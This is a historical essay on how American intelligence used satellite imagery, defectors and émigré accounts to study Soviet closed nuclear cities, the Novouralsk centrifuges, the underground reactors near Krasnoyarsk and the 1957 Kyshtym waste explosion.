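In *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (1999), Bukharin, Cochran and Norris used declassified Corona photographs to describe the closed nuclear cities. They found that the other cities had much the same layout as Sarov. The boundary was often easy to see because the fences had an isolation strip beside them. Railway spurs ran to the separate technical areas, and some cities also had an airfield or a helicopter pad.

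The security measures therefore made the cities easier to recognise from space. A fence around hundreds of square kilometres of forest kept people on the ground away from the plant, but photo interpreters could infer from it that the area inside was important.

Interpreters then looked for evidence of what the city did. At a site that made fissile material, they could usually see the reactors or the enrichment buildings, along with electrical switchyards, cooling-water systems and waste ponds. By 1999, Bukharin and his co-authors could check the photographs against memoirs, official histories and the accounts of Western visitors, which the interpreters of the 1960s did not have.

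Zelenogorsk, then called Krasnoyarsk-45, was one of the easier cities to interpret. Its enrichment plant, about 3.5 kilometres west of the town, has four connected buildings, each about a kilometre long. It draws cooling water from the River Kan and returns it there, and a large power station stands three kilometres to the north. Each building was about 80 times as long as the smallest detail in the first Corona pictures, so even the 1960 camera could have shown them.

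The plant began producing enriched uranium in October 1962, according to Bukharin and colleagues. By July 1964, American intelligence was predicting that it would reach full capacity in 1967. A Corona satellite photographed the finished plant in May 1970, but nobody could tell from the outside that centrifuges were replacing the diffusion machines.

Sarov, a weapons design centre, had no such plant and was harder to detect. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence first detected it by intercepting communications. A U-2 then photographed it on 5 February 1960, and the film showed a building for testing warhead explosives.

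*SAM Activity Near Sarova, USSR*, a 1961 CIA interpreters' brief, shows what an early Corona satellite could add to aircraft photography. The satellite had photographed four anti-aircraft missile sites and a support base, roughly along a line from northeast to southwest. Aircraft had already photographed the base and two of the missile sites, one of which was under construction in the earlier pictures and now looked complete. The other two sites were new to the interpreters. They had not seen this arrangement of missile sites anywhere else in the Soviet Union.

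They learned almost nothing new about the institute. Scattered cloud covered 30 to 40 percent of the complex, and they could not tell whether there were more missile sites under the cloud. The scale of the photographs was also too small to interpret the installations further. Later Corona pictures were sharp enough to show the city's layout. The restricted area was a hexagon, with the town in the north, the warhead assembly plant in the west and many test sites in the southern woods.

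Warhead plants were also hard to identify. Interpreters looked for warhead assembly cells, storage bunkers, and buildings surrounded by earth banks, which protect neighbouring buildings if explosives go off. The photographs of Lesnoy show a group of banked buildings at the northern end of the production area. A few kilometres away, a railway spur leads to caverns dug into a mountain, where the Soviets stored warheads.

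No single feature was conclusive. Ordinary explosives factories also use earth banks, for example, and even in 1999 Bukharin and his co-authors could only presume that the banked buildings at Lesnoy were for explosives and warhead assembly. The evidence for a warhead plant was the combination of such buildings, their location inside a closed city, and warhead storage nearby.

### Gambit and the closer look

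In July 1963, the Air Force launched the first Gambit, a satellite for examining places that analysts already knew about. A Gambit photograph covered only about 120 square nautical miles, while a Corona photograph could cover thousands of square miles, but Gambit showed more detail. Its resolution improved from about four feet at first to two feet by 1966, and a new camera introduced that year commonly achieved six inches. As with the U-2, planners had to choose their targets, but they could now use Corona's pictures to do so.

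Gambit soon provided the close-up photographs of the Ozersk plutonium works that Francis Gary Powers had failed to bring home. Six Gambit missions flew between late October 1963 and June 1964, and interpreters revised their reports on the site almost monthly for much of that time. They wrote that the new film showed "details not previously discernible". By July 1964 they had described three reactor areas, the chemical processing area and a separate production area called Tatysh, where the Soviets made plutonium metal and weapon components.

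Interpreters estimated a reactor's capacity by comparing it with the American reactors at Hanford. They also photographed transformers at an angle, especially in China, to measure their size and shape and better estimate the power going into a plant.

Interpreters could still misjudge what a plant did. American intelligence at first believed that the Chinese nuclear plant at Baotou was producing plutonium, when it was making a uranium compound for enrichment. Cautious interpreters therefore indicated how certain they were. In a report from November 1970, released by the CIA, they identified five research reactors at Melekess, on the Volga, but called another building only a "possible" fuel factory. Their 16-page report from a month earlier, CIA's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970), covered the housing and industrial areas of the closed city near Krasnoyarsk, whose reactors were inside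 a mountain.

Satellites were also useful for watching a known site over many years. The Soviets tested most of their new aircraft at Ramenskoye, an airfield about 25 miles southeast of Moscow. American attachés knew about it well before Corona, and in 1953 one photographed a new heavy bomber there. Richelson (2016), in *Target*, reports that the airfield was among the highest-priority targets for the first successful Corona mission. By 1967 Corona and Gambit satellites had photographed it on 36 missions.

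Interpreters could not tell some of the aircraft at Ramenskoye airfield apart on film from August 1964. By 1971, with the last Corona camera, they could count them by type. In one part of the airfield they identified nine bombers, seven MiG-25 fighters, two airliners and a supersonic transport. They also used satellite and ground photographs to describe an unfamiliar four-engined jet, now known as the Ilyushin-76, which had first flown only a month earlier. Richelson considers such first looks far more important than the counts of known aircraft. But by the time a new aircraft appeared at Ramenskoye, its designers had usually been working on it for years.

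### The list in 1965

By 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified most of the large sites in the Soviet nuclear weapons program. The table is based on the list Bukharin compiled from a 1965 National Intelligence Estimate.

| Type of site | On the list | Missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Production of plutonium and enriched uranium | Every centre | None |
| Uranium processing | Some plants | Other plants |
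| Weapons design | Sarov | Snezhinsk |
| Warhead assembly | Lesnoy and Trekhgorny | The assembly plant inside Sarov |
| Non-nuclear warhead parts | Zarechny | Factories and institutes in Moscow, Yekaterinburg, Novosibirsk and Nizhny Novgorod |

The list includes all ten closed nuclear cities except Snezhinsk, the second weapons design centre. The CIA may still have known about Snezhinsk, since it had its own name for the city, Kasli, and Corona photographed the restricted area at some point. But interpreters may not have known what the place was, because it had no production reactors or enrichment buildings and was only 20 kilometres from the much larger plutonium works at Ozersk.

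The list probably came only partly from Corona. Witnesses had already led analysts to Ozersk, Seversk and Novouralsk, and intercepted communications had led them to Sarov. For the nuclear cities, Corona mainly confirmed and added to what analysts had learned from other sources. Its clearest discoveries were military bases. It photographed every Soviet complex for launching medium-range, intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles, including Plesetsk, which Powers had been trying to reach.

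The most important gaps were in ordinary cities. Bukharin thinks it is unclear whether the CIA knew in the 1960s about the institutes and factories in these cities that designed and made the essential non-nuclear parts of warheads. When the assembly plant at Sarov began work in 1951, a factory in Balashikha, near Moscow, cast metal shells for its bombs, and another in Leningrad assembled them. The outer casings came from Moscow and the explosive components from Dzerzhinsk. None of this work required a reactor, a huge power supply or a large area of fenced forest, so from above these factories would have looked much like their neighbours.

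The Soviets also enriched uranium at Angarsk, a Siberian city that was never closed. If Bukharin is right that American intelligence had identified every centre for making fissile material, it must have found the Angarsk plant too, even though it was in an open city. By the late 1980s the Soviet nuclear industry had some 150 institutes and facilities, so the ten closed cities were only its most visible part.

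American analysts understood this limitation fairly well. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Concealing Strategic Weapon Programs*, a National Intelligence Estimate filed with those of 1965, judged that the Soviets had been most successful at hiding research and development and less successful once they began testing. The analysts did not believe that the Soviets had concealed any large deployment of weapons. They expected new weapons to remain undetected for several years of development and doubted that better intelligence collection would change this.

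The paper also acknowledged that it could not prove its conclusions, because American intelligence would not know about a weapon the Soviets had hidden completely. Its confidence came partly from the variety of its sources. To hide a large program, the Soviets would have had to evade photography, interception and human sources all at once, and in the paper's view Moscow did not yet have enough reason to pay for such an effort.

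### Tents, canvas and camouflage

The Soviets took some measures against overhead photography. Workers at a nuclear test site prepared devices under a tent. The KGB claimed in its annual report for 1967 to have done "significant work" on camouflaging nuclear weapon depots and other sites from satellites. In 1973, the government set up a State Technical Commission to coordinate defences against foreign technical intelligence of every kind.

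At Ramenskoye, crews covered new aircraft with canvas. As late as the early 1980s, interpreters knew one fighter only as a covered shape, because it was under canvas in every satellite photograph. They eventually identified it as the MiG-29 after a satellite photographed it uncovered while it was being towed across the airfield. But in 1981 interpreters could make out the drooping nose and bubble canopy of another aircraft under its canvas, and they estimated that it was 66 feet long.

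These measures worked best for objects small enough to cover or move. A tent could hide the details of a bomb but not a kilometre-long enrichment plant, its power lines and the town where its workers lived. For plants of that size, the Soviets relied on keeping outsiders from learning what was inside.

Bukharin judges that long-range technical systems were the best American sources on the Soviet nuclear program, but he adds that the West had few reliable sources on the ground. It therefore struggled to follow developments inside the plants, which left significant gaps in its knowledge.

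## What stayed hidden inside known sites, from the 1950s to the 1990s

By 1965 American intelligence had found every Soviet centre for making plutonium and enriched uranium, but satellite photographs showed only the outsides of buildings. At Novouralsk, analysts kept assuming that the plant enriched uranium only by gaseous diffusion after Soviet engineers had begun installing gas centrifuges. Near Krasnoyarsk, they could see a closed city but not its reactors, which were inside a mountain. Near Semipalatinsk, some analysts thought they had found a beam weapon when the Soviets were testing parts for a nuclear rocket.

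### The centrifuges at Novouralsk

A centrifuge has to spin extremely fast for years without breaking. At certain speeds a long, thin rotor bends and shakes, and it may destroy itself while accelerating through them. According to Bukharin (2004), *Understanding Russia’s Uranium Enrichment Complex*, Soviet specialists proposed in early 1952 to make the rotor short enough to stay below the first of these speeds. The rotor stood on a thin needle, a magnet steadied the top, and fixed scoops drew off the gas. Each machine did very little of the enrichment, but Soviet factories could make simple, reliable machines in huge numbers.

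In October 1955 the government ordered a pilot plant of 2,435 centrifuges at Novouralsk to test whether thousands of connected machines would keep running. It started up in 1957. Podvig puts its capacity at about 1,500 separative work units (SWU) a year. At 211 SWU per kilogram and 20 kilograms per warhead, the plant would have needed almost three years to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The machines kept running, and after a first small industrial unit, the government ordered a large plant on 22 August 1960.

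The large plant opened in three phases, from 1962 to 1964 according to Bukharin and from 1964 to 1966 according to Podvig. Podvig estimates that the plant raised Novouralsk's capacity by about 40 percent, adding some 720,000 SWU a year, enough for about 170 warheads.

A National Intelligence Estimate of 16 July 1964 stated, as Bukharin quotes it, that the size of the Soviet diffusion complex "tends to indicate" that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely. The reasoning was that a government with a much cheaper method would presumably stop building diffusion plants, and the Soviets were still building them. Angarsk had completed its fourth diffusion building only in 1963, and Zelenogorsk was still adding diffusion machines.

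How wrong the analysts were depends on whose dates are right. If Bukharin's are right, the whole plant was finished or nearly finished when they wrote. If Podvig's are right, at most the first phase had started, and the analysts were more wrong about the next two years than about the plant's state at the time.

Either way, the reasoning had the weakness of treating the two methods as alternatives, when the Soviets used both for about 30 years. They had committed to the newer diffusion plants before they knew that centrifuges would work on a large scale, and they wanted more enriched uranium than either method could supply alone. Once a diffusion plant existed, it also made sense to keep running it until there were enough centrifuges to replace it. Zelenogorsk had both methods on one site. According to Podvig, the first centrifuges there began operating in June 1964, a month before the estimate,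 in a building officially called the "chemical purification plant".

The analysts also had almost no chance of noticing the new plant from its electricity use. By the time the Soviets had replaced all their diffusion machines, Bukharin reports, power consumption had fallen tenfold and capacity had risen two- or threefold. Each unit of enrichment therefore needed 20 to 30 times less electricity. If diffusion took 6,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU, centrifuges would have taken 200 to 300. At the higher figure, the large plant at Novouralsk would have drawn:

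720,000 × 300 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 25,000 kilowatts, or 25 megawatts

Early machines were less efficient than later ones, but even if they drew 50 megawatts, that would have been within the CIA's margin of error, which was 150 megawatts in its 1959 estimate of the site's power supply.

The buildings also revealed little from the outside. The pilot plant occupied a disused diffusion plant, and the first industrial unit took up part of a working diffusion building. From 1962 engineers stacked the machines in layers, which later let them fit very large numbers into the old diffusion halls. The roof would have looked much the same to an interpreter comparing photographs from before and after such a conversion.

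### What the Americans knew about the design

American officials knew a good deal about the centrifuge itself. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had helped develop it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, came home in 1956. According to the National Security Archive, the Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington in early 1957 for a full briefing. It then hired him to reproduce the machine at the University of Virginia, where he worked from 1958 to 1960 and showed that it ran well.

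But Zippe had left before the Soviets built the pilot plant. Another returnee, a skilled worker named Kaiblinger, had helped with the centrifuge project at Sinop and told the Americans that he had seen little progress there. He also passed on a German colleague's opinion that nobody could expect the method to find industrial use. The remark was probably sincere, but it was years out of date, so the cooling-off period had succeeded completely in this case.

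In 1960 the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, studied whether other countries could use centrifuges to make bombs. It reported no sign that anyone had successfully run even two connected centrifuges. By then the Soviets had been running more than 2,000 for about three years. The study also found that a small plant would need only about four megawatts and a modest building, and would be hard to detect, especially in an industrial country, so there was good reason to distrust the lack of evidence.

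The 1964 estimate therefore failed because Americans based it on the diffusion plants they could see. They had heard of the Soviet centrifuge, did not think it was unworkable, and knew that a centrifuge plant could exist undetected.

### Zippe's patent and the Soviet silence

After his return, Zippe worked on fast rotors with the German firm Degussa. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that at a 1957 conference he realised how advanced his Soviet team's designs were. He then patented what he called the short-bowl centrifuge.

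Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, considered this plagiarism of a Soviet invention. In a passage that Bukharin translates, Sinev recalls that the managers of the nuclear program decided not to react. A protest would have revealed Soviet interest in centrifuges, and they wanted the West to believe that the Soviet Union still used inefficient diffusion plants. For the same reason, they could not patent the design abroad. Another participant later complained bitterly about the damage to morale and the money lost.

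It is hard to say who invented the centrifuge. Bukharin credits Soviet specialists with the decisive idea of 1952, but a group of Germans and Soviets under Max Steenbeck, including Zippe, had been working on the problem for years. Western engineers generally call it the Zippe centrifuge.

The Soviets kept their centrifuges secret for a long time. In his classified 1967 history, Lowenhaupt listed the centrifuge among the methods they had never used, although their pilot plant was already ten years old. That same year Novouralsk began replacing its diffusion machines with centrifuges, which by 1971 provided almost 80 percent of its capacity, according to Podvig's figures.

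Western companies were soon paying the Soviet Union to enrich uranium. The Soviet government offered the service to foreign customers in 1968, signed a contract with France in 1971 and made the first delivery from Novouralsk in 1973. Centrifuges had probably done most of the enrichment. Customers did not need to know how the uranium was enriched, and they could easily attribute the low price to a state-run economy.

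The public learned about the centrifuge plants at the end of the 1980s. Soviet officials were describing them to visiting Americans by July 1989, and Sinev published his account in 1991. He wrote that the concealment had lasted more than 30 years, which fits if he was counting from the pilot plant. The CIA may have found out earlier, but the American estimates that Bukharin cites stop at 1965, so they do not show when its analysts changed their minds.

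Meanwhile the design had spread. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole centrifuge plans from a Dutch plant whose technology owed much to Zippe, and Pakistan used them to build a secret enrichment plant. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge of the 1960s type without foreign help, and that a secret program would be enormously difficult to detect. The Soviet case supports his claim about detection, but the Soviets had large diffusion plants on the same sites, which explained the fences, guards and power lines. A country that built only centrifuges would not have that cover.

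### The reactors inside the mountain

At Krasnoyarsk-26, now Zheleznogorsk, the Soviets hid the reactors themselves inside a mountain. Construction began in 1950 on the east bank of the Yenisey River, and the builders tunnelled out space for three plutonium reactors and a chemical plant. The table lists the evidence in the order it reached Western intelligence, according to Lowenhaupt and Burr.

| Date | Evidence | What it suggested |
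|---|---|---|
| By 1948 | Moscow had closed Krasnoyarsk to foreigners | Secret work somewhere in the region |
| Early 1951 | The defector Icarus reported trainloads of mining equipment from the Saxon uranium mines | A uranium mine |
| 1952 | Every administrative centre in one area had vanished from the official list | The approximate location |
| Mid-1950s | A returned German prisoner repeated talk of many kilometres of concrete-lined tunnels | Something more elaborate than a mine |
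| Early 1957 | A recovered balloon camera showed a new city and enormous excavations | A very large project, possibly underground |
| Mid-1957 | A witness described a plant that was entirely underground | Perhaps an atomic installation |
| August 1957 | Cloud hid the site from a U-2 | Nothing new |
| 1960s onwards | Satellites photographed the city and the surface buildings | A major nuclear site |

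Icarus was right about the equipment but wrong about its purpose. He knew that the sender was a uranium mining company, so he assumed that the recipient was too. The prisoner had spent several years on the site as a construction worker, but he knew of the tunnels only from what others told him. Still, the tunnels he described were unlikely to belong to an ordinary mine, because few operators would pay to line so many kilometres with concrete.

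By the summer of 1957 Lowenhaupt was already treating the place as an atomic site, one of a second generation after those in the Urals, but he did not know what it made. He described it as "possibly underground" and hoped that sharper photographs would reveal its function. They could not have revealed much, because the important parts were under the rock.

The 1957 witness came closest to revealing what was hidden inside. He reported eight watchtowers around the perimeter and strict controls on movement between workshops. Intense heat rose from the elevator shaft all day, and sweating workers came to the buffet for free milk. Regulation No. 303 made excessive curiosity punishable, and commanders forbade the guards even to speculate about what the plant was for.

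The heat probably didn't come from a reactor. According to Burr, plutonium production began only in 1958, and in mid-1957 the builders were still finishing the plant. The heat may have come from machinery, welding or poor ventilation. An analyst who took it as proof of a working reactor would have been right about the plant's purpose, but for the wrong reason, and would have dated the reactor's start a year too early.

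By 1965 analysts had recognised Krasnoyarsk-26 as a centre for making fissile material, but judging its output was much harder. Its reactors were inside a mountain, so analysts could not measure the reactor buildings from the air as they had at Tomsk.

The rock could not hide the cooling water that the reactors discharged into the Yenisey or the krypton-85 that the chemical plant released. If each reactor made about 500 kilograms of plutonium a year, like the similar reactors at Tomsk, it would have given off about 1,400 megawatts of heat on average. The Yenisey carries roughly 3,000 cubic metres of water a second past Krasnoyarsk, so one reactor would have warmed the fully mixed river by only about a tenth of a degree. The warming would have been much greater close to the outlet, where it could have kept ice from forming in winter. An analyst might infer from this that a reactor was running,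 but it would be a poor way to measure how much plutonium it made. Krypton-85 measurements gave a total for the whole country that could not easily be divided among the sites.

This gap mattered because the site produced so much plutonium. Three reactors each making 500 kilograms a year for 30 years would have produced 45 tons, nearly a third of Podvig's estimate for all Soviet weapon-grade plutonium. Two of the reactors shut down in 1992, and the third ran until 2010 because it also heated the city.

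### The "beam weapon" near Semipalatinsk

In the early 1970s American satellites photographed an unusual complex under construction at the Semipalatinsk proving ground. American analysts knew little about it, and the names it was given reflected that. The CIA called it PNUTS, for Possible Nuclear Underground Test Site, and the Air Force called it URDF-3, for Unidentified Research and Development Facility.

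Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, believed that the Soviets were developing a weapon there to destroy incoming nuclear warheads with a beam of charged particles, such as electrons or protons. He retired in early 1977, and that May the magazine *Aviation Week & Space Technology* made the case public. The magazine described a long building with very thick concrete walls and steel spheres about 58 feet across. Keegan thought the Soviets would use the spheres to contain powerful explosions, possibly nuclear, and turn the energy into pulses for the beam. The magazine also reported that satellites had detected hydrogen in the upper atmosphere that might have come from tests at the site.

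Keegan's side had some good arguments. Soviet physicists were among the best in the world at building accelerators and generating short, powerful pulses of electricity. The complex was plainly expensive, and no other explanation for it had satisfied everyone. American scientists had also underestimated Soviet ones before, most painfully in 1949. Keegan thought the sceptics were again assuming that the Soviets could not do something because the Americans had not managed it.

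Most of the physicists whom the government consulted disagreed, and the Carter administration publicly denied that the Soviets had made a breakthrough. Their main objection was that such a weapon would be extremely hard to aim. The Earth's magnetic field bends a beam of charged particles into a curve, whose radius is:

radius in metres = momentum in GeV/c ÷ (0.3 × magnetic field in teslas)

A beam of electrons with a momentum of 1 GeV/c, which would take a large accelerator to produce, follows a curve with a radius of about 67 kilometres in a magnetic field of 0.00005 teslas. After 10 kilometres it would be about 750 metres off a straight line. A gunner could allow for the bend, but to hit an object two metres wide at that distance, he would have to predict it to within about 0.3 percent. Air would also scatter the beam and absorb its energy, and in space the particles would repel one another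 and spread out.

These objections made a working weapon unlikely, but they did not settle what the building was. Governments can spend heavily on research that leads nowhere, so the complex could have been a beam laboratory even if the weapon was impossible.

The answer came after the Soviet Union collapsed and Kazakhstan, where the proving ground lay, became independent. At a conference on nuclear power in space, held in Kazakhstan in September 1992, foreign specialists learned about the test reactors. The Soviets had used the complex to develop a nuclear rocket engine, which heats hydrogen in a reactor and expels it to produce thrust. The United States had tested similar engines in Nevada until the early 1970s.

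Much of what had puzzled the analysts fits this purpose. Thick concrete shields people from a reactor, a test stand needs large tanks of gas, and a test releases a lot of hydrogen. Keegan's analysts had described the complex reasonably well and were right that it was important and related to nuclear energy. But they had started from a weapon they feared and found a role in it for each thing they saw. Like the analysts of 1964, they had good photographs of the outside and had to guess the rest, but this time they overestimated how advanced the Soviets were.

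### Fissile material and warheads after 1991

Moscow never published the true totals, even after the Soviet Union ended, so the American estimates cannot be compared with them directly. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, notes that Russia lifted much of the secrecy around its nuclear weapons complex in 1995 but did not declare how much fissile material the Soviet Union had made for military purposes. The United States has also kept many of its estimates secret.

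In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986 and that the country had more than 1,200 tons of highly enriched uranium. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona reported much lower figures for uranium and plutonium from Alexander Rumyantsev, who held the same post in the 2000s.

| Quantity | Figure | Origin | How firm it is |
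|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade uranium made by mid-1961 | 76 tons | American estimate, about 1961 | Probably about a quarter too high |
| Weapon-grade uranium made by 1988 | 1,250 tons | Podvig | Within about 120 tons, if his assumptions hold |
| Highly enriched uranium, 1993 | Over 1,200 tons | Mikhailov | A minister's statement without published records |
| Highly enriched uranium, 2000s | 533 tons | Rumyantsev | Precise, but unclear what it covers |
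| Weapon-grade plutonium made | 145 tons | Podvig | Depends on assumed reactor power |
| Plutonium, 2000s | 66.6 to 93.3 tons | Rumyantsev | Unclear what it covers |
| Warheads at the 1986 peak | 45,000 | Mikhailov | A minister's statement without published records |
| Warheads in 1992 | 30,000, give or take 5,000 | CIA testimony to Congress | The CIA's own range |

Podvig's uranium figure is the best documented. He used Russian histories of the four enrichment plants to estimate that they had produced about 400 million SWU by the end of 1987. He then subtracted 107 million for power-station fuel and exports, 28.5 million for naval reactors and 0.5 million for research reactors, which left 264 million for weapon-grade uranium. The uncertainty in that remainder could change the answer by 110 tons either way. Not knowing how much uranium-235 the plants left in their waste adds another 40. If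 the two errors are independent, they combine to give:

√(110² + 40²) ≈ 117 tons, which Podvig rounds to 120

Mikhailov's figure agrees well with this, although neither proves the other. Rumyantsev's 533 tons can hardly be the Soviet Union's total production, because Russia had agreed in 1993 to sell 500 tons from dismantled weapons and kept thousands of warheads. He may have counted only material outside weapons, or only certain stores. Without knowing what he counted, nobody can use his figures to test an American estimate.

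Podvig estimates that centrifuges did about 70 percent of all Soviet enrichment up to 1988. Anyone who estimated the Soviet uranium stock from electricity use, assuming the plants still relied on diffusion, would therefore have missed most of it. This may help explain why Mikhailov's uranium figure surprised so many people in the West.

Plutonium estimates are less certain. According to Diakov, outside analysts have had to assume how much power each reactor produced from year to year. They have had to do this even for the reactors inside the mountain, although Western visitors have now seen the site.

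The warhead figures differ partly because Mikhailov was speaking of 1986 and the CIA of 1992, after several years of Soviet and then Russian dismantling. Even so, the peak he gave was about 12,000 higher than Western analysts had generally believed. They could count missiles, bombers and submarines with some confidence, but not artillery shells, mines and spare warheads in storage bunkers.

The figure of 45,000 may be high. Even if all 145 tons of plutonium had been available in 1986, which was not the case, the warheads could have averaged only about 3.2 kilograms each, roughly half the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. That is possible, since later designs needed less plutonium and some weapons may have used only uranium. Mikhailov may also have included warheads waiting to be dismantled.

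## Secrets learned late from émigrés and defectors: the 1957 nuclear accident and the biological weapons program

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the plutonium works in Ozersk, the closed city that the CIA called Kyshtym. Returning Germans had already helped the agency locate the works, but the papers it released in 1977 do not show that air sampling or photography revealed the explosion. Most Western experts first heard of it in 1976, when an exiled Soviet biologist mentioned it in a magazine. Human sources were even more important in exposing the Soviet biological weapons program, much of which looked from outside like an ordinary drug industry.

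### What the CIA heard

Separating plutonium from reactor fuel leaves a liquid so radioactive that it heats itself. The Ozersk works kept this waste in underground tanks that needed constant cooling. According to Burr, the cooling system for one tank failed. The liquid dried out, and the salts left behind exploded. The explosion was chemical, not nuclear, but it threw much of the tank's contents into the air, and the wind carried some of them northeast over farmland and forest. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until June 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* puts the contaminated area at about 400 square miles (1,000 square kilometres) and the number of people evacuated at 10,000.

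Foreign seismic stations were unlikely to notice an explosion so much smaller than a bomb test. The Soviets were also testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere that autumn, so any waste that reached the sampling aircraft would have mixed with debris from the tests.

Rumours of the 1957 accident reached the CIA within eight months. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* includes some of the CIA's early reports. The table compares the main reports with what is now known.

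| Date of report | What the source described | Comparison with the accident |
|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | Soviet visitors to the Brussels world's fair spoke of an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province that spring, with several score dead | Right province, about six months late |
| March 1959 | An accident at the "Kasli" atomic plant in the winter of 1957; food shops closed in the city of Kamensk-Uralsky | Close to the right date and place |
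| August 1959 | Radioactive soil in Chelyabinsk province; the authorities resettled people from several places | Right |
| February 1961 | Burned villages whose residents could take only the clothes they wore; an explosion at Kyshtym in March 1958 | Right place, about six months late |
| December 1961 (two reports) | A terrific explosion in April 1960 or May 1961, red dust on the trees, and hospital patients with peeling skin | Wrong dates; possibly a garbled memory or another event |
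| September 1976 | An explosion in about 1956 that lit up the sky and that newspapers explained as the northern lights | About a year early, but a Chelyabinsk newspaper did run an article about an aurora on 6 October 1957 |

The sources mostly agreed on the province, but they gave dates from about 1956 to May 1961. An analyst could have concluded that there had been several accidents, or that people were exaggerating a small one. Most sources were also repeating what others had told them. The source of the February 1961 report had himself seen signs forbidding people to drink from the Techa River, but the river's contamination was a separate problem. He had heard that it was highly radioactive as early as 1954, three years before the tank exploded.

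The CIA later listed 26 of its own documents on the 1957 nuclear accident, at least 18 of them written between 1958 and 1963. It withheld 15 of the 26, so the released papers do not show whether anyone had worked out what happened. But an undated summary on the Kyshtym plant mentions an explosion that injured hundreds of people, so at least one analyst had connected the rumours with the right site.

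A few rumours also reached the Western press. Soran and Stillman (1982), in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, cite an April 1958 report in a Copenhagen newspaper of a "catastrophic accident" and a 1959 report in an Austrian newspaper of an accident at a Soviet atomic plant. Neither story attracted lasting attention.

### Medvedev, Tumerman and the doubters

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist, lost his citizenship and settled in London in 1973. On 4 November 1976 *New Scientist* published his article *Two decades of dissidence*, about dissent among Soviet scientists. To explain why nuclear physicists had begun to support geneticists against the government, Medvedev (1976) described an explosion of buried reactor waste in the Urals in 1958. He wrote that winds had carried the radioactive dust hundreds of miles, that tens of thousands of people had been affected and that hundreds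 had died.

Medvedev had assumed that Western experts already knew about the accident. Instead, Sir John Hill, the chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "a figment of the imagination". *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals* (Patterson, 1979), a review of the book Medvedev wrote in reply, adds that the physicist Edward Teller and Harold Agnew, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, also doubted him and demanded concrete evidence.

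Medvedev's account was harder to check because he placed the waste near the wrong town, Blagoveshchensk, some 300 kilometres west of Ozersk. In December 1976 the CIA's photo interpreters looked for a nuclear waste site near Blagoveshchensk and found none. The US energy research agency had no record of nuclear work there either, though one of its officials guessed that Medvedev might be unsure of the location.

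That same month Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel in 1972, wrote to the *Jerusalem Post* in support. He had driven between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk in 1960, according to Soran and Stillman, or in 1961, according to Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach's *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979). About 100 kilometres from Sverdlovsk, a sign warned drivers to cross the next 20 or 30 kilometres at top speed without stopping. Tumerman saw no people, herds or cultivated fields, only the chimneys of destroyed houses.

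Tumerman, a careful witness, later told Soran and Stillman that he had personally seen at least 100 to 150 square kilometres of forbidden land, but that he knew of the explosion only from people in the area. His account was therefore strong evidence of the evacuation but weak evidence of its cause. A CIA report of March 1977 describes almost the same drive, including the chimneys and the driver who refused to stop for water. Its source may well have been Tumerman, so it should not count as independent evidence.

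In November 1977 the CIA released part of its file to Critical Mass, an American group that campaigned against nuclear power. The papers made it hard to deny that something serious had happened, but officials still rejected Medvedev's explanation. In January 1978 Dale Myers, an under secretary at the new Department of Energy, told a congressman that its safety analysts had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident caused by the explosion of radioactive wastes". American nuclear safety officials then visited the Soviet Union and showed their hosts a newspaper article about the accident, but the hosts said they knew nothing about it.

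### Finding the contaminated land in ecology journals

Medvedev answered his critics with Soviet scientific papers. In 1958 an old professor had invited him to study the effects of radiation at a secret installation near the accident, and he had refused because of the heavy censorship. He knew the names of colleagues who had accepted. They published almost nothing on the subject until the late 1960s, when the censors began to allow papers about plants and animals in "experimentally" contaminated places. The papers did not explain how the places had become radioactive and almost never gave their locations.

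Ecologists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, who ran their own radiation studies, repeated and extended Medvedev's search. One of them, Stanley Auerbach, explained the method to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 1979, in a briefing that the commission transcribed as *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979). By then his group had found at least 115 papers, published in many journals over about ten years.

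The ecologists first asked whether the contamination could have been a real experiment. One paper reported on 21 contaminated deer. Deer range widely, and these were presumably part of a larger herd, so the contaminated area had to be big. Three lakes mentioned repeatedly in the papers covered between about 4.5 and 20 square kilometres. The soil in some places contained more than a millicurie of strontium-90 per square metre. Over 25 square kilometres, the smallest area Auerbach thought likely, that would be at least 25,000 curies, far more than any ecologist would deliberately spread over open country.

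The Oak Ridge ecologists located the area by comparing the trees, animals and soil types listed in the papers with Soviet maps of where each occurred. Only the part of the Urals around Chelyabinsk had the whole combination. The group also had a direct check, because one author had let the name of Chelyabinsk province into print. British analysts had used much the same reasoning in 1951, when they overlaid weather maps to find a group of German scientists.

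To work out the cause, the group compared levels of strontium-90 and caesium-137. Fission creates the two isotopes in similar amounts, and both have half-lives of about 30 years, so waste of almost any age should contain roughly equal radioactivity from each. Some of the Soviet soil studies reported over 100 times as much radioactivity from strontium as from caesium. Neither a bomb nor a damaged reactor would leave so little caesium. It had probably been removed at a chemical plant, either deliberately, to make radiation sources, or by accident, in a process hot enough to vaporise it.

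Cerium-144 indicated the age of the waste because it decays quickly, with only about 1 percent remaining after five years. One of the lake studies reported a large amount of it at the start, which suggested that the waste was only one or two years old when it escaped. This did not fit Medvedev's description of waste that had lain in the ground since the start of the nuclear program.

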